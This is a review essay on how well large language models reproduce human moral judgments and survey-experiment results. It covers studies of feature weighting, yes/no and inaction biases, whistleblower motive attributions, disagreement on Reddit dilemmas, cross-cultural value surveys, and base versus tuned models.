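*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can predict new experiments. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans and asked GPT-4 to answer as members of a representative sample would. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended.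 Testing on these studies is a much better safeguard against memorized results than the one in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it knew the papers and took its denial as reassurance.

GPT-4 still overestimated the effects, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. If the overestimate is that consistent, a researcher could roughly halve the predicted effects. But halving would not correct a prediction in the wrong direction, such as GPT-4's for the motion detector.

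Even the repeats published in 2026 rely heavily on old models. Garcia and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Chu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 for their main results. Models that reason before answering might follow the causal structure of a story more closely, or they might give one answer even more consistently. Almeida and colleagues have put their materials and code online, so their eight experiments would be convenient for testing this.

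## Whether models weigh the features of a case as people do

Each experiment in the last section varies one or two features of a story. Researchers can pool stories from many such experiments to estimate how much each feature affects people's judgments and how much it affects a model's. A model could match people's judgments fairly often and still respond to different features.

### Labeling a story

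Nie, Zhang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in *MoCa* (2023). They took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In 144 of the stories, the question is whether someone caused an outcome; in the other 62, all from four papers, it is whether a harmful act is morally permissible. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no.

In one of the moral stories, you are an explosives expert preparing to demolish a skyscraper. A teenager several floors below is about to set off a charge by accident, which would bring the building down on him, you and a crowd of spectators. He can't hear you. You can prevent the explosion by dropping a cinderblock on his head, which will kill him. Seventy-two percent of the people asked said this was permissible.

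The story has several features that earlier research linked to moral judgment. The teenager's death is the means of saving the others, and killing him takes personal force, both of which usually make people less accepting of a killing. But he would have died in the explosion anyway, and you are among the people saved, both of which usually make people more accepting. The 72% is the net result of these features, so this story alone can't show how much each one contributed.

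To separate them, the researchers compared averages across stories. Let p_k be the share of people who answer yes to story k, or the model's probability of answering yes. If n₁ stories have a feature and n₀ have its opposite, the feature's effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{with feature}} p_k \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{with opposite}} p_k$$

The explosives story adds 0.72 to each of the totals for harm as a means, personal force, and unavoidable harm. If Δ for unavoidable harm were 0.2, people would say yes 20 percentage points more often when the victim was going to suffer the harm anyway.

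The labels for the moral stories came from the original papers. Two experts labeled the causal stories independently, and they agreed on 89% of the labels that either assigned.

The estimate is only reliable if the features vary independently of each other. Takemoto ensured this in the Moral Machine experiment by generating the scenarios at random, but psychologists don't write stories at random. In one pair in the collection, about a burning building, the first version has personal force and harm as a means, while the second has neither. The average rating in the original study differed by almost two points between the versions, but the pair doesn't show which feature was responsible. Nie and colleagues hoped that drawing on many papers would keep features from varying together, but acknowledged that their estimates could be biased. This is a real concern for the moral stories, which came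 from only four papers.

### Agreement rose, but the weights differed

For the main comparison, the researchers classed each story as yes (over 60% of people said yes), no (under 40%) or ambiguous, and classed the models' answers the same way. On the moral stories, agreement was 27% for an early GPT-3 model, 32% for text-davinci-002 and 42% for GPT-4. It was only 20% for text-davinci-003, the model with the 0.95 correlation.

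Even 42% is below the 47% that a rule calling every story ambiguous would have scored, since people were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories. The chat models were at a disadvantage because they gave the same answer each time the researchers repeated a question, so they could match an ambiguous story only by replying "not sure". A fairer measure for them uses only the 33 stories on which people leaned clearly one way. It gives the probability that a model's answers lean more strongly toward yes for a story people accept than for one they reject, and random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.61.

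The effects of individual features differed more.

| Feature | Usual finding in people | Models in MoCa |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means or a side effect | More accepting of side effects | None clearly more accepting of side effects |
| Personal or impersonal force | Less accepting of personal force | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people |
| Avoidable or inevitable harm | More accepting of inevitable harm | ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 were much more accepting of it than the other models |
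| Agent benefits, or only others do | More accepting if the agent benefits | Two small GPT-3 models matched people; text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |
| Acting on the threat or on its victims | Prefer to act on the threat | No clear preference |

The result for personal force seems to conflict with Garcia and colleagues' finding that text-davinci-003 endorsed impersonal sacrifices far more often than personal ones. But the two studies used different stories, and Greene's personal dilemmas often differ from his impersonal ones in more than force. For example, pushing the man off the footbridge also uses his death as a means, while diverting the trolley doesn't.

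A prompt can raise a model's overall agreement with people while making it worse at telling apart the cases that people judge clearly. Nie and colleagues used an automatic search to find instructions that would bring text-davinci-002's answers closer to people's. The best one for the moral stories was "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their results. It raised agreement from 32% to 40%, but on the stories where people leaned clearly one way, the model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.46, about the level of chance. A model can produce both changes by giving middling answers to more stories, which raises agreement when nearly half of them are ambiguous. People weren't consistent consequentialists, since they overwhelmingly refused to kill five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others.

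### Missing a feature or giving it little weight

A feature might have no effect on a model's answers because the model gives it no weight or doesn't detect it. Nie and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 passages from the stories and asked it to label the features. It labeled 71% of the moral features correctly, but its accuracy was only 58% on whether the harm was a means or a side effect, below the 62% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. At least for this model, the missing preference for side effects could be a failure to identify them.

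That explanation works less well for GPT-4. The researchers asked each of four models to explain 20 of its answers that had differed from people's, ten causal and ten moral. The smallest model misstated the facts in 11 of its 20 explanations, while GPT-4 never did. In explaining their answers to the moral stories, Claude, ChatGPT and GPT-4 seemed to apply a fixed principle regardless of circumstances, usually in favor of doing nothing. This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

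*Discerning What Matters* more directly tests whether models recognize relevant features. It compares six models with lay people and professional philosophers on tasks such as picking out the morally relevant details of a case and saying how much they matter. The models generally did better than the lay people on standard vignettes, but several did worse when the relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones. Most vignettes in moral psychology contain little besides the relevant details, so this weakness may not show up in studies that use them.

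### Inaction and the word "no"

People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. MoCa labeled this difference only in its causal stories. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for it by giving 22 moral dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

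Thirteen of the 22 dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. In these, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so strict rule-following can't explain it. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when people must decide whether to save water in a drought. In those, the models were more altruistic than people.

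A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because researchers usually ask whether someone should act. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You could be asked whether you would leave the call to help, or whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Someone who favors inaction should answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A model that answers no to both contradicts itself, so its answers don't show which option it favors.

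Asking both questions separates the two tendencies. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses helping when "yes" means helping, and p₋ the probability that it endorses helping when "no" means helping. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here z is the model's stance on helping and b is its bias toward answering "yes". Both range from -1 to 1. If a model always stays in the meeting, p₊ and p₋ are both 0, so z is -1 and b is 0. If it always answers "no", p₊ is 0 and p₋ is 1, so z is 0 and b is -1.

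Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in this way in a second study with 474 new participants. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. According to 404 Media, the gap between the wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. The models still tended to recommend inaction. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday conflicts from a web forum.

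In the final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the base version and Centaur, a version tuned on answers from psychology experiments, did not. Maier told Dolan that training the model to behave as its company and users wanted had induced the biases. Cheung and colleagues write more cautiously in the paper's abstract that the biases "likely arise" from tuning models for chatbot use.

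The caution is warranted because the comparison covers one family of models, and because a base model can look unbiased simply by answering almost at random. In that case p₊ and p₋ are both about 0.5, so z and b are both about 0. Centaur's result is more informative than the base model's because Centaur predicts people's answers well in many other experiments. Its result suggests that tuning doesn't in itself create these biases, and that the tuning data matters.

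### What newer models do with a yes-or-no question

Other features of the answer format can distort comparisons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices could depend on whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments, including how well they match people's, could not be upheld.

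Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the yes-no bias. Huang queried the models 1.35 million times on 20 dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Half of the yes-or-no questions listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first, to distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for where it was listed.

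Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, with b = -0.91 when "yes" came first. Reversing the order shows that -0.70 of this was a bias toward the word "no" and -0.21 a preference for whichever option came last. With "no" first, the preference for the last option favors "yes", so b would be -0.70 + 0.21 = -0.49. Most of the bias disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

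GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased on the same test, at -0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant "yes", the model showed a bias of 0.42 toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed. It tended to agree both that it approved of an act and that it opposed the same act. So current models don't all lean toward "no", and a model that looks unbiased on the yes-or-no test may have a different bias.

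These biases also affect estimates of how models weigh features. MoCa's moral stories all ask whether an act is permissible. If a pull toward "no" lowered every answer by the same amount, it would cancel when one average is subtracted from another. Huang found that it doesn't work that way. The pull is strongest when the model is nearly undecided, and a simple curve describes this:

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

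Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, estimated from separate ratings, m is the strength of the pull, and s measures how gradually answers change as the stance changes. For example, with m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the two wordings give answers 32 percentage points apart if the model is undecided (θ = 0), but only 6 points apart if it strongly favors one side (θ = 0.9). A feature that makes stories harder to decide will therefore seem to change the verdict partly because the bias has more effect when the model is less decided.

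Huang instead lets the model state its decision in its own words, then has another model classify it. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite verdicts. The median correlation between these verdicts and the separate ratings was 0.87. This method makes a model's verdict easier to measure, but Huang did not test whether the verdicts match people's.

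### The physician who reports fraud

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares the motives that people and models attribute to an act. In its scenario, Dr. Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

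The human answers came from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version and rated Dr. Bauer's motives and character from 1 to 6. The motives were following a moral duty, helping others, benefiting oneself and harming others. Five models rated the same items, with 200 simulated participants for each version and each sample. The simulated participants roughly matched the human ones in age, gender and student status.

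The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with the smaller sample's at 0.90 to 0.95, and with the larger sample's at 0.75 to 0.94. These figures mean little because two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers will correlate at 0.90 or more one time in 20. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Dr. Bauer's character about the same for keeping quiet (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08). People rated his character 2.70 for keeping quiet and 3.38 for going to the newspaper.

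Comparing silence with the average of the three kinds of report is more informative. The table, which uses the smaller human sample, shows how much each rating rose or fell when Dr. Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
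| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | -0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -0.73 | -3.07 | -2.76 | -1.06 | -0.31 |
| Harming others | +0.66 | -0.15 | -0.38 | +0.49 | -0.20 | +0.26 |

Both people and models rated reporting as reflecting better on Dr. Bauer's character and showing a stronger sense of duty. Every model also rated it as a sign of wanting to help others, but people on average did not. Rescaling can't remove that difference, because shrinking GPT-4o's 2.60 to nearly zero would also flatten all its other ratings of that motive.

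The rise in people's ratings of the wish to harm comes mostly from the newspaper case. They rated this motive 2.06 when Dr. Bauer kept quiet, 1.98 for a report to the compliance department and 3.68 for going to the newspaper. GPT-4o rated it only 1.76 in the newspaper case, and DeepSeek 1.32. Gemini and Llama matched people more closely than the averages in the table suggest, since their ratings of this motive rose by about 1.1 points from silence to the newspaper, compared with 1.6 for people.

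Wu and Dreher also examined how motive ratings were related to character ratings. Among people, each extra point for wanting to harm others was associated with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the other motives held constant. The association was weaker or absent in most of the models, and the difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five, with Gemini just missing the threshold. The models seldom rated this motive highly, which leaves less variation from which to estimate an association. Because participants rated motives and character together, the result doesn't show that people or models inferred a motive first and judged character from it.

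The study covers one scenario, and Wu and Dreher did not register their analyses in advance. They also can't tell whether the models' more favorable ratings of whistleblowers come from pretraining, tuning or the way the models use the scale.

### From the same verdict to the same grounds

Two judges can agree on every case in a study and still have different reasons. Suppose one objects only to personal force, and the other only to using a death as a means. Both accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man off the footbridge. They would also agree on the two burning-building stories, and on any other case that has both features or neither. They disagree when a case has only one. For example, if pulling a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the man onto the track, the first judge accepts it because it involves no personal force, while the second rejects it because the man's death is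 still used as a means.

This can be put more exactly. Suppose each judge's rating is a weighted sum of a case's features, with weights w_j for people and v_j for the model, and the two have the same average rating. If the features vary independently across cases, then

$$\text{average squared difference in ratings} = \sum_j (w_j - v_j)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(f_j)$$

where Var(f_j) is how much feature j varies across the cases. No term can be negative, so a small difference in ratings requires similar weights on every feature that varies much. When features go together, the formula gains cross terms that can cancel the others, as they do for the two trolley judges. Agreement on verdicts is therefore good evidence of similar weights in a study that varies features independently, and poor evidence in one that uses whatever vignettes were available. It is no evidence at all about a feature that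 never varies.

Arguably, a researcher often needs only the verdict, and Wu and Dreher accept that models may be useful for predicting some average responses. Requiring models to reach verdicts for the same reasons as people is also stricter than any standard applied to human participants, who often agree on a verdict for different reasons. The human weights in MoCa are themselves averages over many people, and perhaps no single participant weighs the features that way.

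The reply is sound as long as new cases combine features much as the tested ones did and nobody needs the reasons behind the ratings. A hospital could use GPT-4o to rank, roughly correctly, how staff would regard colleagues who reported fraud. But the ratings would reveal little about why staff mistrusted the one who went to the press, which is that people suspect a wish to do harm.

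## Agreement where people disagree or come from different cultures

Most studies so far compare a model's rating with the average human rating, which can hide disagreement. If everyone rates an act 4 on a seven-point scale, people are more or less indifferent, and the standard deviation is 0. If half rate it 1 and half rate it 7, the average is still 4, but nobody holds that view and the standard deviation is 3. A model that answers 4 matches the average perfectly in both cases.

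### The employee and the smugglers

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) took 12 dilemmas that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies and gave them to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. In the Company scenario, people can hand an employee over to smugglers, knowing the employee will die on the journey; shoot the employee themselves; or do nothing and risk being killed by rebels. Participants read the scenario in Persian or English and rated each option from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). The table shows the percentage who chose each rating, with averages calculated from the published percentages.

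| Option (language) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average | ChatGPT | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over (Persian) | 40 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2.84 | 2 | 3 |
| Hand over (English) | 20 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 3.85 | 2 | 3 |
| Shoot (Persian) | 68 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.89 | 1 | 2 |
| Shoot (English) | 59 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.98 | 1 | 2 |
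| Do nothing (Persian) | 63 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.14 | 1 | 4 |
| Do nothing (English) | 58 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2.09 | 1 | 4 |

Among participants who read in English, the average rating for handing the employee over is close to 4, but only 14% chose 4 and the rest were spread over the whole scale, so no single answer could represent them well. An answer of 4 would differ from a participant's rating by 1.75 points on average, compared with 1.88 for Sonnet's 3 and 2.26 for ChatGPT's 2. Sonnet's 4 for doing nothing is a more straightforward error, because most participants clearly condemned that option.

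Opinion was even more polarized on a dilemma about taking a comatose patient's organs to save five others. Of those who read it in Persian, 31% chose 1 and 18% chose 7, while fewer than 12% chose 4. ChatGPT answered 1 and Sonnet answered 2.

Barabadi and colleagues seem to have recorded only one answer per model for each question, which can't show how much a model's answers might vary over many runs. The answers also depended on the version. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice 82.4% of the time, and Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 70.6% of the time.

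### Dilemmas grouped by consensus

Comparing the spread of answers requires many answers from both people and models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum for judging personal conflicts. Because models have trained on a great deal of text from this forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical language. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never recognized as coming from the forum.

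That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five bands of nearly equal size by consensus, the share of people who gave the more common verdict. Consensus runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity.

They then asked ten models about each dilemma, collecting as many answers from each model as there were human judgments. For dilemma i, the distance between the two sets of verdicts is

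$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|$$

where each P is the share of verdicts that call the behavior acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers call it acceptable, the distance is 0.3.

The average distance across all the dilemmas was 0.23 to 0.25 for three OpenAI models and 0.29 to 0.34 for the other seven, which included three Claude models. The models came close to people when consensus was above 0.9. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the OpenAI models' distance rose to about 0.34. If people are split exactly in half, a distance of 0.34 means that a model gives the same verdict 84% of the time. The favored verdict was usually "acceptable".

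These figures can be compared with those of two very crude raters. A rater that always gives the majority verdict has a distance of 1 minus the consensus, which averages about 0.05 in the highest band, 0.45 in the lowest and 0.25 overall. A rater that calls every behavior acceptable exactly half the time also averages 0.25 overall, but its distance falls from 0.45 in the highest band to 0.05 in the lowest. The OpenAI models therefore did about as well overall as either crude rater, but their distances varied across bands much more like the majority rater's.

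So for any rater that mostly repeats one verdict, the distance will grow as consensus falls. A thoughtful person asked the same question 32 times would probably do the same, and would score just as badly on evenly split dilemmas. The result is strong evidence against treating repeated runs of one model as a sample of people, but much weaker evidence that any particular verdict was unreasonable.

Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the distance only to 0.22. Personas didn't help either. The distance was 0.29 when their ages and genders were sampled from those reported by forum users, and 0.27 when their profiles were inferred from users' posting histories.

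A more successful method told the model which moral values to weigh, using combinations sampled from people's own explanations. This cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.08 overall, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The 0.05 is oddly low. With 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities should show a distance of about 0.07 by chance. The method also needs human explanations to sample from, so it can't replace asking people.

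People's explanations drew on a wider range of values than the models' did. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and grouped them into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models mostly cited values that people also cite often, but repeated them far more. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The gap in variety was wider for the more divisive dilemmas.

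Some of this difference may be stylistic. Thirty-two strangers will describe the same concern in many ways, while one model tends to reuse its phrases. The extraction step could count those different wordings as different values. All ten models were also tuned, so the study can't show whether the narrow range comes from pretraining.

The human verdicts have limits too. Reddit users who choose to judge strangers' conflicts are not a random sample of any population, and they can read each other's comments before they post. The researchers also dropped verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault, which removed two of the ways people express a mixed view.

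### Which Americans

A norm also depends on who gives the ratings. Kirgis used a nationally representative American sample, which is better than a self-selected forum but still averages over a politically divided country. Earlier research that Kirgis draws on found that American liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. The models differed from the national average in the liberal direction, so they may have been closer to liberal Americans than to the country as a whole, but Kirgis didn't compare them with each political group separately.

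The finding that more capable models were further from people comes from a principal component analysis, which condenses many ratings into a few axes that capture as much of the variation as possible. Kirgis plotted the models and the human average on the first two axes. Differences over loyalty explained most of the first axis. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human average. Smaller and older models were closer, as were those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The plot leaves out any variation outside those two axes, and each developer contributed only two to six models. The result is reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 to 2025 drifted away from people, but not that greater capability moves models away from people in general.

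*AI Psychometrics* found that earlier models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity in a questionnaire about moral values than politically moderate Americans did, the opposite of what Kirgis found. The two studies used different questionnaires as well as different models, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the models alone.

### Country averages

Two international surveys let researchers test models on many countries at once. In the World Values Survey, people rate how justifiable they find behaviors such as divorce, bribery and cheating on taxes, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In the Pew Research Center's 2013 survey, people said whether behaviors such as gambling and abortion were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

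Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared about 20 models with both surveys, on 19 topics in 55 countries for the first and eight topics in 39 countries for the second. For most models, they measured how much more probability the model assigned to a sentence such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" than to the same sentence with "never justifiable". They averaged this difference over five pairs of opposite terms and rescaled it to run from -1 to 1. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini directly for a number.

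Many of the smaller or older models had correlations near or below zero. Llama 2 70B's correlation was -0.33 on the World Values Survey and -0.60 on Pew, so size alone did not guarantee agreement. GPT-4o reached 0.50 and 0.62, respectively.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reported far higher figures. The researchers asked 20 models to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason step by step about whether people there would accept the behavior, and then give a score from -1 to 1. They averaged five scores for each question. Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with the World Values Survey, at 0.90.

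| Model | 2025 comparison: World Values Survey | 2025 comparison: Pew | *EvalMORAAL*: World Values Survey | *EvalMORAAL*: Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | -0.04 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The same models appear in both studies, so most of the improvement must come from how the researchers questioned and scored them. A near-zero correlation in the first study is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks information about other countries' morals. Reasoning before answering can't explain all of the improvement, because *EvalMORAAL* also scored Llama 3.3 70B from sentence probabilities, using nearly the same sentences as the first study, and got a correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.04. It also lists probability-based scores for Claude models, although Anthropic doesn't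 provide token probabilities, so the direct ratings are safer to rely on.

The 0.90 correlation may also be misleading, for much the same reason as the 0.99 on Schröder and colleagues' list. It pools 1,045 combinations of country and topic, and some topics get low ratings nearly everywhere. If differences between topics made up 80% of the variance, a rater that ignored the country and gave each topic its worldwide average would reach 0.89. A better test would be whether the model orders the countries correctly within each topic.

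In *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation between models' moral ratings and people's averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, so the models' ratings accounted for 67% of the variance in Western regions and 37% elsewhere. The models also disagreed with each other a good deal about homosexuality, abortion and divorce in countries where religion is influential.

A model that applied roughly Western ratings everywhere would produce this regional gap, and other work fits that explanation. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models tend to compress the differences between countries. Asking in another language doesn't seem to solve this. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a multilingual model in several languages and found that its moral answers changed with the language but didn't preserve the differences between countries. Its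 answers again matched people's best for Western, rich and democratic countries.

### Underestimating moral concern outside the West

The largest human sample comes from *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, 90,802 people in 48 countries had rated, from 1 to 5, statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question, producing 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

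They measured the overall error for a country as the distance between two points in six dimensions. If h_k is the country's average for value k and m_k is the model's estimate, the error is

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

This distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Because it squares each error, only the signed differences show whether the models' ratings were too high or too low. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in other countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They rated purity and equality too low for most countries.

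The researchers tested whether English was the cause by surveying another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and prompting the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The same pattern appeared with a different theory of morality, which centers on forms of cooperation such as reciprocity and helping family, and with data from 63 countries.

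Zewail and colleagues' models were predicting other people's answers, whereas Kirgis's were giving their own ratings. Both sets of models gave too little weight to purity, but their errors differed on authority. Zewail and colleagues' models overestimated how much Westerners care about it, while Kirgis's were more lenient than Americans about defying it. A researcher therefore can't safely infer how a model will predict a population's ratings from the model's own ratings, or vice versa.

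Some of the error may come from differences in how people use rating scales. Mohammadi and colleagues note that people in some cultures may avoid extreme answers, and people in others may agree more readily with whatever a questionnaire states. A model that misjudged these habits would appear to misjudge moral concern. This makes little difference to a researcher who wants simulated participants, because a good simulation would reproduce the habits too. It matters more for the stronger claim that models portray some nations as less moral than they are. The human sample was also recruited online, so it may overrepresent educated and internationally connected people, especially in poorer countries.

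In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The survey data support this well for research that compares countries, but they are less relevant to a psychologist who wants rough American averages for a list of clearly good and bad acts.

### Easy items and familiar raters

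Such lists produced most of the highest correlations. The raters were mostly American, and many of the acts were ones that few people would defend or that few would condemn. Dillion and colleagues' correlations by gender and age group add little breadth to this evidence, because every group rated the same American statements.

How much an average reveals about individual people depends on how much they disagree. Let V_b be the variance between the items' averages and V_w the typical variance among people rating the same item. The noise ceiling on r for individual people's ratings is then

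$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V_b}{V_b+V_w}}$$

For Schröder and colleagues' 30 original statements, V_b is 8.33 and V_w is about 2.6, so r is 0.87. For the three options in the Company scenario, rated in English, V_b is 0.73 and V_w is 3.00, so r is 0.44. In this scenario, knowing the norm perfectly would leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained, though three options are too few to represent contested dilemmas in general.

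A similar calculation applies across countries. If a model's ratings correlate at 0.95 with American averages, and those averages correlate at 0.6 with another country's, the model's correlation with the other country could be anything from 0.32 to 0.82. The two countries' averages are probably much closer than that for theft or cruelty to children, so the American result may hold there fairly well. For divorce or homosexuality, researchers would have to ask people in the other country.

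## Predictions of base models and tuned models compared

To separate the effects of pretraining and tuning on moral ratings, researchers would ideally give a model's base and tuned versions the same vignettes, extract their ratings in the same way, and compare each version's ratings with human participants' ratings. If both versions matched people equally well, pretraining would be enough to produce the agreement.

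No one seems to have published item-level correlations for a base model and its own tuned version on the same rated vignettes. Few studies of moral judgment come close. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1, but on yes-or-no dilemmas. Wu and Shi compared two versions of Gemma on a whistleblower's motives, but used a different prompt for each. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as predicting people's choices in experiments and economic games, and neither base nor tuned models do better on all of them.

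### Getting comparable answers from both versions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that base models can't reliably write out answers on a rating scale. It therefore scored the base and tuned versions of each model by the probabilities of the numbered options, averaged over two orders of the options. This treats both versions the same way, but it can change the results for the tuned version. On a questionnaire about values, the profiles this method produced for four tuned models had rank correlations of 0.98, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.54 with the profiles from the same models' ordinary written answers. For the model at 0.54, the scoring method could easily affect the results more than the tuning does.

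The output of base models also depends heavily on how the prompt ends. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) had models predict people's choices in economic games. About 90% of the base models' probability fell on valid decisions when the prompt ended in a half-finished data record with a gap for the decision, but less than 10% did when the ending was looser.

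Base models may be unable to do some tasks at all. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had models score texts against written criteria and concluded that base models of the sizes it tested couldn't do this. The paper therefore doesn't count the difference between a base model and its tuned version as an effect of tuning, because that difference combines the ability to act as a judge with any knowledge that tuning added. A low correlation between a base model's moral ratings and people's would be ambiguous in the same way, since the model might lack the ability to rate or the relevant moral knowledge.

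*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used several controls to compare OLMo-3 before and after tuning. It measured the gap between what a model chooses when told to act and what it chooses when told to judge. Both models got the same plain text, which stopped just before the letter of the chosen option, with the options in eight different orders. Each scenario also had a matching version without the pressure, so any distortion that affected both equally would cancel out. The gap appeared before and after tuning, which suggests that it comes from pretraining, though the paper treats the base model's figure as a measurement in that format only. The gap also measures a model's consistency with itself, not its agreement with people.

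### The Llama model that reached 0.99

A more direct result may have been published in 2025, but Schröder and colleagues didn't say whether their Llama 3.1 70B, the model Centaur was built on, was the base or the tuned version. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) treats Centaur as a further-trained version of the Llama 3.1 70B base model. It also lists base models by their plain names and adds "Instruct" for tuned ones, and Schröder and colleagues use the plain name. Their Llama was therefore probably the base model, although researchers sometimes leave out "Instruct" when they mean the tuned version.

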